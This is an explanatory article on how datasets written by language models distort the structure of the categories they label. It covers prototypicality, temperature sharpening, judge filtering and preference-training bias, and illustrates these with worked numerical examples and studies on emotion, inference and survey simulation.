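# How Model-Generated Labelled Data Changes the Categories It Is Meant to Measure

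## Labelled data, categories and typical examples

A labelled dataset is a collection of examples, each tagged with its category. A message might be tagged "angry", a forum post "toxic", and a customer's question with its purpose. Researchers use such datasets to train classifiers, which are programs that assign categories to new text. They also use them to measure, for instance, how well a system detects lies, or whether a language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) represents anger internally. For a long time, people wrote nearly all of the text in these datasets. Language models now write a good deal of it, because they are cheaper and faster than people and because, in fields such as medicine, an invented record need not expose a real patient.

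Correctly labelled examples can still represent a category poorly. A thousand generated messages might all express anger but include none of the sulking or half-amused irritation found in a thousand messages from real people. Counting correct labels will not reveal this gap, so one has to examine how widely the examples vary, how close they come to neighbouring categories, and how many unusual cases they include.

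### Text first or label first

The older way of making a dataset starts with existing text. The SemEval-2018 emotion dataset, a standard benchmark, consists of Twitter posts that annotators later labelled for emotion, and each post could receive several labels. People wrote the posts for their own reasons, not to provide good examples of anger, and the annotators had to interpret them as best they could.

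With a language model, the researcher can reverse the order by naming a category first and then asking for text that fits it. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) made counterparts of several human datasets this way, including the SemEval one. Their simplest prompt described the task and gave the average length of the human texts. Fuller versions added human examples for the model to imitate.

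Generated data are labelled examples whose text comes from a language model, usually one that was given the label before it wrote. Human-sourced data are examples whose text people wrote, and which people usually labelled as well. A tweet that GPT-4 has labelled still counts as human-sourced, because a person wrote it. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) similarly orders model-made data by how much freedom the model has, from labels for existing text to free-form text. In one of its pairs, the label "fun" suits both the human text and the generated one, but their styles differ. A fan's rambling, unpunctuated post proposes a day of hashtags and jokes for the singer Zayn. GPT's version, written to a prompt that asked it to keep the same intent, begins "Hey guys, let's all share our favorite moments" and ends with an exclamation mark.

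People also sometimes write examples to fit a given label. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, crowdworkers read a photo caption and then wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A model can do the same job, which makes the corpus useful for comparing human and model writing. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave several models the crowdworkers' instructions and the same captions, so any differences between the datasets come from the writer and not from the order in which the work was done.

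### Better and worse members of a category

A construct is what a dataset is meant to measure, such as anger, toxicity, intent or deception. Anger can't be measured directly, so texts stand in for it. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should provide evidence that such proxies fit the construct, by showing that the measure varies with related concepts but not with nuisances such as topic or length. Much work skips this step. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that definitions of the phenomenon being measured were often missing or contested, and that researchers frequently took tasks from existing data without making sure they represented the phenomenon.

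An account of what categories are like helps in judging whether texts represent one. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and other psychologists assembled the case against the classical view, dating back to Greek philosophy, that a thing either meets a category's definition or does not, and that everything that meets it is an equal member. People accept that robins and penguins are both birds, but they also agree that the robin is the better example. Rosch pointed out in *Principles of Categorization* that a penguin is "technically a bird", but no one would say that of a robin. In a sentence about twenty or so birds on the telephone wires outside a window, "sparrows" can replace "birds", but "turkeys" makes the sentence ludicrous.

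A category member's prototypicality is how good an example of the category people judge it to be. Researchers can measure it by asking people to rate members on a scale, or by asking them to list members and noting which ones come up early and often. The two methods tend to give similar results. People are also quicker to confirm that a typical member belongs to the category than that an atypical one does, and they agree about typicality even for categories whose boundaries they dispute. Rosch added that "the prototype" is a manner of speaking, since people judge birds to be more or less typical and no single bird is at the centre of the category.

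Models do not reliably name the same members of a category that people name. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to name kinds of 187 ordinary things, such as dogs and pasta, and collected 24,659 answers. They gave several models the same task and found little overlap with people's answers. The study tested only lists of nouns and small or mid-sized models, so its findings may not apply to larger models or to categories such as angry messages.

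The reasons some members of a category are better examples than others matter a great deal for generated data. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) took 20 items from each of six categories. The furniture items, for example, ranged from chair, the most typical, to telephone. They asked 400 students to list attributes of these items, with a minute and a half for each item. An attribute scored one point for every item in the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores. The items with high sums were the ones people had rated as typical. Four of the categories had only one attribute common to all 20 items, and the other two had none. Further experiments found that the more typical a member was, the less it shared with members of contrasting categories.

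If a dataset includes only the most typical examples of two categories, the members of each category will resemble one another more, and the two categories will resemble each other less. Models that write examples for a given label may have roughly this effect. This may be partly because the people who rate a model's answers during training favour familiar text, an account that *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) adopts.

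### Putting numbers on the shape

Category structure, or category geometry, is how a category's members spread out and where the category lies relative to others. To measure it for texts, researchers usually turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These numbers place each text at a point in a space with many dimensions, where the distances between points can be measured. The separation ratio is the distance between two categories divided by the spread within them. A high ratio means compact categories with clear space between them. The same calculations work on ratings, and *Too Categorical to be Human*, a comparison of how people and models judge emotional situations, uses distances of this kind.

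Activations are also lists of numbers, the intermediate results that a language model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. If a probe can distinguish honest statements from lies using only the activations at one layer, that layer contains information that separates them. But that information may not be about lying as such, and the model may not use it.

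Probes and other detectors usually produce a score, and AUROC measures how well those scores separate positive from negative examples without a cut-off. It is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC depends on the dataset as well as the detector, so easier examples raise it even when the detector hasn't changed.

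### Anger and disgust on one scale

Suppose a measurement places every text on a line, with anger towards the left and disgust towards the right. In this invented example, human-written anger texts centre on 0 and human-written disgust texts on 2. Both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.5, so they overlap heavily. Model-generated anger texts centre on −0.5 and model-generated disgust texts on 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two categories are equally common, and every label in both datasets is correct.

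The best cut-off is the midpoint, which is 1 in both cases. For human texts, the cut-off is one unit, or two thirds of a standard deviation, from each centre, so 75% of a normal curve falls on the correct side. For generated texts, the distance is 1.5 units, or three standard deviations, so 99.9% falls on the correct side.

| | Human-sourced | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Centres of anger and disgust | 0 and 2 | −0.5 and 2.5 |
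| Standard deviation within each | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Separation ratio | 1.3 | 6 |
| Best cut-off | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy at the cut-off | 75% | 99.9% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | over 0.999 |
| Texts within half a unit of the cut-off | 21% | 2% |

The narrower spread raises accuracy more than the wider gap does. Accuracy would be 84% if the centres moved apart and the spread stayed at 1.5, and 98% if the spread shrank to 0.5 around the human centres.

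The generated dataset scores far better than the human one, but it represents human anger and disgust less accurately in every row of the table except the cut-off. A classifier that learns the cut-off from generated texts will still classify 75% of human texts correctly, which is the highest accuracy possible on this scale. However, a classifier that fits its probabilities to the generated curves would give a text at 1.5, slightly to the disgust side, a 99.8% chance of expressing disgust. Only 61% of human texts at that point do, so the classifier would be wrong on about four in ten of them despite its near-certain predictions. The generated texts also leave out much of the range of human anger, since almost all the generated anger lies between −2 and 1 and about a third of human anger lies outside that band.

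It is easy to slip from "a classifier separates these texts" to "these are good texts". *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models* (2025) embeds generated emotion texts, trains a classifier on the embeddings, and treats the result as confirmation that most of the texts are "sufficiently distinct". No doubt they are. So are the generated anger and disgust in the table, and nothing follows about how distinct the human emotions are. (The paper does look at variety as well, and notes that its texts for joy and pleasure were more alike.)

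Lago and colleagues come closer to a real version of the invented example, because they compare generated texts with human texts directly. They trained the same network on each dataset and recorded how much probability it gave to the correct label for every text during training. Most of the generated sentiment and emotion datasets were easier to learn than the human ones, but networks trained on the generated datasets did much worse on human test sets. On a five-way sentiment task they scored between 38% and 43%, compared with 58% after training on human text. On emotions, where the score measures overlap between predicted and true labels, they scored 26 to 41, compared with 59. This is worse than the result in the invented example, where the cut-off was still correct. Some of the loss may be due to labels that people would dispute, which the study could not easily check.

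Generated data can still be useful for training. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* reports that for some classification tasks, generated data matched or beat human-authored data, by up to 15.4 percentage points on F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. But a dataset can help a model separate categories while misrepresenting the cases within them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, list fidelity and utility as separate qualities, and observe that most evaluations measure only how a model performs after training on the data.

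### Distortion and other faults

Distortion is a systematic difference between a dataset's category structure and that of the human category it represents. Several more familiar faults resemble or accompany it, and each needs a different remedy.

People check most readily for wrong labels. Proebsting and Poliak read 300 sentence pairs from each of their sources and agreed with 94.3% of the labels in GPT-4's set, compared with 92.7% in the human set. But the table above describes a dataset with perfect labels and the wrong structure. Checking its labels would not reveal the problem, and there would be no wrong labels to correct.

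More data in principle averages out random noise, which has no preferred direction, but it does not correct distortion. Another ten thousand generated texts would only fix the centre of anger more firmly at −0.5. In practice noise and distortion can be hard to tell apart, because noise widens a category. Sometimes much of the human spread is error from tired annotators and garbled posts, and the narrow generated category is what remains without it. One way to check is to test whether the variation repeats. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) had 72 Americans rate emotional situations on 17 dimensions, such as how pleasant or how effortful each would be. Agreement between raters was modest, at 0.441 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, when each person's situations were split at random into two halves, individual differences in one half matched those in the other fairly well, with a correlation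 of 0.66, which pure error would not produce. People do appraise the same situation differently, and a dataset that removes these differences has lost part of the category.

Generated text commonly has low variety, meaning that it repeats the same words or ideas. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), a study of data for fine-tuning language models, reports a mean diversity score of 89.15 for human-written data and 79.60 for synthetic data, and finds that vocabulary grows much faster as one reads through the human texts. But wording can vary independently of a category's structure, such as its proportions of mild and extreme cases. If a model rewrote a hundred furious messages in a hundred different vocabularies, the diversity score would rise, but every message would still be furious. A collection of stock phrases could range from mild annoyance to rage in the right proportions and still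 have a low diversity score.

Lago and colleagues provide some evidence that removing repetitive texts does not fully solve the problem. They removed texts that overlapped heavily in wording, and often had to generate between 3 and 25 times as many texts as they needed to have enough left. The emotion data from Gemma 27B, the largest model they used, still lacked the hard-to-learn examples found in the human data. Prompts had no consistent effect on how learnable the texts were, even when they asked explicitly for ambiguous ones. However, the finding about missing hard examples was read from a plot for one model and one prompt. Hard-to-learn examples are also not necessarily atypical, since a text can be hard to learn because its label is wrong.

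A shift in topic can look like distortion when nothing has happened to the construct. Li and colleagues show why with an idealised embedding that keeps the construct (*c*) and everything else about a text (*z*) in separate places. The squared distance between texts *i* and *j* is then a plain sum:

‖*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ‖² = ‖*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ‖² + ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖²

A model might set all its angry texts in traffic jams and all its disgusted ones in restaurants. If the emotions contribute 1 to the squared distance between the two categories and the settings contribute 8, the distance is 3. If both emotions had the same settings, it would be 1. The different settings would make anger and disgust look further apart even though the emotions had not changed. This example assumes that an embedding keeps emotion and setting separate. Real embeddings mix them, which makes the problem worse, and Li and colleagues argue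 that no amount of unlabelled text can separate them without further assumptions. Comparing generated and human texts on matched topics removes the most obvious part of the problem.

Stylistic artefacts are habits of wording that correlate with a label. Proebsting and Poliak tested for them by asking a classifier to judge whether a sentence follows from a caption, without showing it the caption. This should be nearly impossible, and with three equally common answers, guessing gets about a third right. The classifier reached 72% on the human corpus and between 86% and 96% on the generated ones. GPT-4 described people as "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly in false statements. Using only ten words, a simple classifier scored above 60% on every generated set, but on the human corpus it barely beat always guessing the most common answer. *The Significance of Style Diversity in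 Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports a similar shortcut in data about users' intents, and finds that more varied style makes classifiers less likely to learn it.

If every generated angry message opens with a phrase like "I am absolutely furious", the phrase is a tic, but it is also a sign that the model produced the plainest and strongest form of anger. One can delete the phrase and measure again. If anger then varies as widely as it does in human text, the fault was in the style, but if the messages stay bunched together, the category itself is distorted. Li and colleagues suggest rewriting texts into a neutral tone and a standard length before measuring anything. This works for some constructs, but a neutral tone would remove the anger one hoped to measure.

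### What human-sourced data can and cannot settle

Comparing model-generated data with human-sourced data can show that the two differ. Calling that difference distortion also requires a reason to think that the human data represents the category more accurately, and human datasets have faults of their own.

Annotators disagree, and the usual ways of handling their disagreement change the category being measured. Li and colleagues draw on research that treats disagreement as information about ambiguity, not as a mistake. A team that keeps only the examples on which everyone agreed will throw out many borderline ones. On the anger and disgust scale, dropping the human-written texts within half a unit of the cut-off raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, so filtering makes the category neater even before any model-generated text is added.

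What people write also depends on the platform and the protocol. Twitter posts show only the emotions that people chose to make public. The captions used for the Stanford corpus came from Flickr, where photographs tend to show people doing things, so crowdworkers who needed a false statement often wrote that someone was asleep, and "sleeping" became a clue to the answer. A classifier can reach 72% without the caption, far above the third expected from guessing, because of faults like this in the human data. The faults also carry over to GPT-4's sentences, on which a classifier trained on the crowdworkers' sentences without the captions scored 88%, higher than on the crowdworkers' own. Proebsting and Poliak take this as a hint that GPT-4 has similar habits to the people it was replacing.

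Proebsting and Poliak cite a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers on one summarisation task had probably used a language model to do it. A recent crowdsourced dataset may therefore include model-generated text labelled as human, and comparing model output with it would understate how much models differ from people.

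## Why models write typical examples

Generated data lean towards typical examples because models learn human writing imperfectly, and because of what researchers do with the texts afterwards. A model that had learned human writing perfectly could write examples for a label without distorting the category. Asked for an angry message, it would produce sulking, sarcasm and open fury about as often as people do.

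### From a label to a text

Suppose a team gathers posts from a platform and has one annotator label each of them. Write *p*(*x*) for how often a text *x* turns up on the platform, and *p*(*y* | *x*) for the chance that an annotator gives it the label *y*. The texts that end up under that label follow the distribution

*p*(*x* | *y*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Odd cases get in by this route. A message that three in ten annotators would call angry has a three-in-ten chance of joining the anger examples, and if people write such messages often, there will be many of them.

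A model that starts from the label samples from its own distribution, *q*(*x* | *y*), which it learned from its training text. This distribution may favour typical examples from the outset, because a request for "an angry message" probably resembles passages where someone illustrates anger more than passages where someone is angry.

Sampling settings can then narrow the distribution. A model writes one token at a time (a word or a piece of one), and a setting called temperature, *T*, raises the probabilities of the candidate tokens to the power 1/*T* before the draw. A temperature below 1 gives a power above 1, which makes likely tokens likelier still. Some kinds of training have a similar effect. Finally, many teams ask a model to judge whether each text fits its label, and they discard the doubtful ones. If γ is the overall power and *a*(*x*, *y*) is the chance that the judge accepts a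 text, the finished dataset is roughly proportional to

*q*(*x* | *y*)ᵞ · *a*(*x*, *y*)

This is only approximate because raising each token's probability to a power differs slightly from raising the whole text's probability to that power. If *q* matched *p*, γ were 1 and the judge accepted everything, the generated data would have the same structure as the human data. Writing examples to fit a label therefore doesn't distort the data by itself. The distortion arises when any of these conditions fails.

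### A category with three subtypes

In an invented example, 60% of angry messages are open accusations, 30% are sarcastic and 10% are icily polite. The model's distribution, *q*, matches these shares exactly, so any distortion comes from later steps. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the shares to 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which become about 78%, 20% and 2% when rescaled to add up to 100%. A judge then accepts nearly all the accusations but few of the icily polite messages.

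| | Open accusation | Sarcasm | Icy politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in human messages | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After squaring and rescaling | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Judge's acceptance rate | 95% | 70% | 30% |
| Share in the finished dataset | 84% | 15% | 0.7% |

A finished dataset of 1,000 messages would contain about 7 icily polite ones, where human data would contain 100. With squaring alone it would contain 22, and with the judge alone, 37. A researcher who knew the human shares could give the 7 messages extra weight, but 7 messages can't show much of the range of icy politeness.

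Actual settings are often milder. Proebsting and Poliak used a temperature of 0.75 for their language inference data, which corresponds to a power of 1.33 and would change the shares to 67%, 27% and 6%. However, they also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. If a single token decided between the three subtypes, that rule would remove icy politeness.

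The example simplifies by squaring the shares of subtypes, whereas sharpening acts on individual texts. If the category consisted of 1,000 equally likely messages, 600 of them accusations, squaring each message's probability and rescaling would leave the share of accusations at 60%. A subtype gains when a few very likely wordings make up most of it. Sharpening therefore favours stock phrasing, and it yields prototypical examples only where the stock phrasings are also good examples of the category. The judge's effect doesn't depend on this overlap, because it rejects doubtful members directly, including those close to a neighbouring category.

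*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) supports the part about the judge, though it used simulated distributions, not text. Models in the study trained repeatedly on data that included earlier output. When new data was simply added to the old, a heavy-tailed distribution kept its width of about 2.0. When a verifier selected which samples to keep, the width fell to about 0.24. In another simulation, where selected output replaced the old data, the smallest component of a mixture disappeared at sample sizes of 100 and 300. People building a labelled dataset usually filter only once, so the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size.

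### Raters who prefer familiar text

The idea that raters' taste for familiar text makes models repetitive comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. It concerns preference training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developers then train the model to produce answers that would earn high ratings. Zhang and colleagues suppose that a rating reflects an answer's true quality plus a bonus for being typical:

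*r*(*x*) = *r*_true(*x*) + α log π_ref(*x*)

Here π_ref(*x*) is the probability that the base model, the one that has only learned to predict text, would give to the answer *x*. A positive α means that raters like predictable answers even when these are no better. Training also penalises the model for straying from the base model, with a strength β. The best policy under those two pressures is

π*(*x*) ∝ π_ref(*x*)ᵞ · exp(*r*_true(*x*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

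When many answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the sharpening changes their relative probabilities. This is often true of data generation, since thousands of different messages would satisfy a request for an angry one. If α equalled β, γ would be 2, as in the table.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bonus using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same score for correctness. Raters still found the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when predictability was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another. This is good evidence that α is positive, but it doesn't give a value for γ, partly because the fit used likelihood per token while the formula uses the likelihood of a whole answer.

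Preference training also can't explain all of the narrowing, because some of it happens earlier. The same study had one family of models, Tulu, continue poems at successive stages of training, and scored how much the continuations differed in meaning. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate sample answers, and then to 10.8% after preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the largest drop comes with supervised fine-tuning in some model families and with preference training in others.

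### Alignment and compression

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) isolates preference training by comparing pairs of models, one with it ("aligned") and one without. The study compares the models' judgements, rather than texts they generate, with people's. In one task, 150 simulated people each named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and did so twice. The repeated answers show how unsure each person is, so if answers differ more between people than between one person's two attempts, people hold different associations. Real participants scored 15.82 on a measure of this difference, and no model reached that level.

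Alignment lowered the score by about 0.5. The effect is reliable but small next to 15.82, so alignment probably accounts for little of the difference between these models and people. The second task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin to estimate the probability that a group held more than one concept of each word. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Alignment reduced it by 0.079. A few unaligned models matched people, but the models generally did not show the extra disagreement about politicians. One pair of models, built on Google's Gemma, went against the trend in some conditions.

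The study supports typicality bias less strongly than it may seem to. In four of the five pairs, the preference training relied on other models' judgements. The fifth used human feedback, but Murthy and colleagues left out its unaligned half, a plain Llama model, because it gave too many invalid answers. Models acting as raters may share people's preference for the familiar, but this experiment can't show whether they do. All ten models were also small, with 7 billion parameters each.

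A different explanation is that models represent concepts in a more compressed form than people do. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared ratings from classic psychology experiments, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, with the embeddings of more than 40 models. Grouping the items by their embeddings reproduced human categories fairly well, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To measure typicality, they checked how close each item lay to its category name, for example whether "robin" was closer to "bird" than "penguin" was. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2.

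The claim about compression is based on a score that adds the information needed to place items in groups to the average squared distance between each item and the centre of its group. The models' groups always scored better than the human categories. But k-means, the algorithm that formed the models' groups, works by reducing that squared distance in the same embeddings. This gave its groups a built-in advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes, so the comparison is weaker evidence about compression than it seems.

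The typicality result is sounder. If a model's representations barely reflect that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, the examples it gives most often may not be the ones people find typical. That would fit the small overlap that Pedrotti and colleagues found between models' lists and people's. However, Shani and colleagues measured how models represent single words, and could not include closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. A model can still write about robins whenever someone asks for a bird, even if its embedding of "robin" doesn't reflect how typical robins are.

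### Words that give the label away

Proebsting and Poliak directly compare sentences written by crowdworkers and GPT-4, and their word counts show the narrowing. One caption described two women hiking in the wilderness. For a sentence that was definitely false, a crowdworker put the women in the living room, while GPT-4 had them swimming in a pool. Thousands of other sentences would also have been acceptable, and in such cases sharpening makes the model favour one answer. If the three labels are equally common, about a third of GPT-4's false sentences involve swimming. Under 4% of the crowdworkers' false sentences contain the word "sleeping", their most frequent clue that a sentence was false.

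GPT-4 kept using swimming as a convenient answer, although it is not a prototypical falsehood. This fits the point that sharpening favours stock phrasing. No judge selected the sentences, because the study did not filter the models' output. The prompt may also have contributed, since two of the words that identified Llama's "might be true" sentences, "Someone" and "catch", came from the example in the instructions.

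Different models also share some of these patterns. Classifiers trained to predict labels from one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on the crowdworkers' sentences. Mixing output from several models may therefore restore less variety than hoped.

### Survey respondents who are too consistent

Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents have run into a similar problem. Their studies compare answers on rating scales rather than texts, but a respondent's profile works much like a label. The researchers tell the model that it is, say, a 45-year-old manager in a large firm, and it answers accordingly.

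Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 263 Lithuanian employees answer 68 questions about their work, their engagement and their attitudes to change. They then gave 37 models eleven facts about each of 100 of these employees and had the models fill in the same questionnaire. A simulated employee's answers varied less from question to question than a real one's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points against 1.19. The models' answers also separated related subscales, such as vigour and dedication, less well. A standard test could not distinguish 33% of subscale pairs in the real answers and 67% in the models' answers. Only one model did as well as people. A simple classifier could tell simulated from real respondents almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 0.99.

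Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model forms one general impression from a profile, such as "hardworking", and answers every related question to match. The results in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) fit this hypothesis. Barrie and Cerina compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans, on 52 questions about attitudes. A single underlying dimension explained much more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's, and the models' answers lacked the weaker secondary patterns. Accounting for demographic traits reduced this consistency far more for the models than for people, so the models seem to derive opinions from demographics more than people do.

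The Lithuanian employees' answers had reliabilities above 0.9 on two of the main scales, so careless answering is unlikely to explain all of their looseness. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) lists similar findings elsewhere, including simulated philosophers whose views correlate too strongly across questions. Models are apparently better at describing the human pattern than at simulating it, since the paper also notes that, when asked directly, they are fairly good at predicting how attitudes go together across a population.

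### Better prompts and stronger models

Raising the temperature often doesn't fix the problem, though it should if sharpening is the cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among options, and more than 94% of calls gave the same one. In some cases the gap between options exceeded 14 on a natural-log scale, which makes one option over a million times as likely as another. A temperature of 2 would still leave it about 1,100 times as likely. In the colour and similarity tasks, Murthy and colleagues found that higher temperatures did little for diversity and often made the answers incoherent. Describing a different person in each prompt helped less than adding irrelevant or scrambled text.

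Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt called verbalized sampling, which uses models' ability to describe a distribution of answers. It asks for several answers at once, with the probability of each. The table gives the paper's diversity scores, averaged across models. A higher score means the texts differ more in meaning.

| | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
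| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

These are large gains, and human raters also found the results more varied. Most of the improvement comes from asking for several texts at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for all the answers with their probabilities worked about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. When GPT-4o produced up to 1,000 answers to simple questions, it covered 94% of the possibilities with the simple request and 92% when also asked for probabilities.

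More varied output does not necessarily match the variety found among people, however. On the Tulu model, the prompt recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity, and the base model is only a stand-in for people. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the names of US states, they closely followed how often the names occur in a large collection of web text. That is a sensible target for state names, but a researcher studying anger would want the proportions found among the people under study, which web text may not reflect. Zhang and colleagues did make one comparison with human behaviour, using simulated conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to give to charity. The new prompt brought the simulated donations closer to the real amounts, especially with larger models.

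Variety can also help where there is no human category to match. An earlier version of *Verbalized Sampling* used GPT-4.1 to write 1,000 competition maths questions and trained a small model on them. Questions from the ordinary prompt lowered the model's average score on maths tests from 27.2 to 26.1, and questions from the most elaborate version of the new prompt raised it to 34.8. Better prompts have helped less with labelled text. Lago and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from prompt style, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could not close the gap in their survey by warning models about bias or showing them real people's answers.

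Stronger models haven't solved the problem either, at least for surveys. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) extended the Lithuanian test to 47 text-generating models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The newest release resembled the human sample less than an earlier one did in 5 of 10 product lines, and it did not improve by more than chance in any of the 10. The best model scored 0.813 out of 1 for similarity, while a purely statistical model that copied the answer frequencies and correlations of other employees scored 0.824. This overall score is an imprecise measure for the present question, because the part that compares correlations is unaffected by a uniform rise in all of them. The models also ran with little or no reasoning.

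The same study tested 14 models that return a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of choosing one. Averaged over respondents, these probabilities came much closer to the spread of human answers than single rounded answers did. Picking one answer evidently discards some of the variety present in the probabilities. However, these models reproduced the correlations between questions less well than most text-generating models did.

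*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that model output can also be more diverse than the text it is meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset. In those cases, a prompt that pushes for more variety could take the generated data further from the human category.

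## Emotion categories in generated data

Psychologists disagree about how distinct emotions are from one another, so it isn't obvious how cleanly a dataset should separate anger, fear and guilt. Three of their accounts of emotion help in judging such a dataset.

### Axes, appraisals and gradients

James Russell's 1980 circumplex model arranges emotions in a circle on two axes, valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how activated a person feels). Sadness is unpleasant and low in arousal, while excitement is pleasant and high in arousal. Anger and fear are close together because both are unpleasant and high in arousal, although people rarely mistake one for the other.

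Appraisal theory separates emotions by how a person evaluates the situation. In 1985, Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked people to recall emotional experiences and rate them on questions such as how fair the situation was and who was responsible for it. People tend to feel anger when they think someone has treated them unfairly, fear when they are unsure what will happen, and guilt when they hold themselves responsible. The theory therefore treats each emotion as a region in a space with many dimensions, one for each kind of evaluation.

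In 2017, Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner analysed people's reports of how short videos made them feel. They found 27 distinct categories with continuous gradients between them, such as from anxiety through fear to horror. If written emotion is similar, many texts should fall between neighbouring categories, and a dataset without such texts is missing part of the range of emotion. However, the study concerned feelings about videos, so it doesn't show how much overlap to expect in text.

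Models reproduce the two axes of the circumplex fairly well. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of images correlated with people's at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal. But its ratings of an image varied less across 20 runs than people's ratings did, as expected from repeated runs of one model. Generated ratings can therefore match people's on average without matching their variation.

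### The same situations, judged by people and models

*Too Categorical to be Human* uses appraisal theory to make a much more detailed comparison. Its benchmark, CoRE, contains 270 everyday situations covering 15 emotions, with 14 to 25 situations per emotion. Participants imagined being in a situation and feeling a named emotion, then answered 17 of Smith and Ellsworth's questions on an 11-point scale. The researchers kept 41 of the 72 participants after excluding those who failed attention checks or skipped too many situations, which left about 3.7 ratings per situation. Eight models answered the same questions, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek R1.

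The study compares people's and models' judgements, not angry or guilty texts written by either, so it is only indirect evidence about generated data. However, a model wrote many of the situations. The researchers started with about five per emotion, drawn from experiences that Smith and Ellsworth's participants had reported, and had GPT-4o expand the set to more than 20 per emotion. Eight students then checked 308 situations, with two students checking each one, and could replace any that seemed unrealistic, extreme or ambiguous. They kept 272 unchanged.

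This check probably removed some atypical situations. That alone can't explain a difference between people and models, because both rated the same set. However, situations that GPT-4o wrote may fit how models sort emotions better than how people do.

Each situation becomes a point with 17 coordinates, and each emotion becomes a cloud of about 18 points. The researchers measured how far apart two clouds are with the 2-Wasserstein distance. When both clouds have *n* points, this means pairing each point in one with a point in the other so that the total squared distance is as small as possible:

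*W*₂(*X*, *Y*)² = min over pairings π of (1/*n*) Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − *y*_π(i)‖²

The distance between emotions is the average of *W*₂ over all 105 pairs of emotions. To measure the spread within an emotion, the researchers randomly split its situations into two halves, calculated the distance between the halves, and averaged over 30 splits. The separation ratio is the distance between emotions divided by the spread within an emotion.

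The ratio was 1.29 for people and between 1.90 and 2.53 for the models. Two identical categories would have a ratio of roughly 1, because two random samples from the same cloud never match perfectly, so people's ratings separate the emotions only modestly. These figures aren't comparable with those in the invented example of anger and disgust, where identical categories would have had a ratio of 0.

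Most of the difference comes from the spread within emotions. Averaged over the eight models, this spread was 33% smaller than for people, while the distance between emotions was 16% larger. The two findings are linked because the researchers rescaled the ratings so that every dimension had the same total variance, which means that less variation within emotions leaves more between them.

They also trained a simple classifier to identify the emotion from the 17 ratings. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the 15 emotions, was 0.26 on people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models'. Guessing would score 0.07. With people's ratings, the classifier mistook half of the disgust situations for contempt and 47% of the shame situations for guilt. With the models' ratings, the rates of these two mistakes were 17% and 23%.

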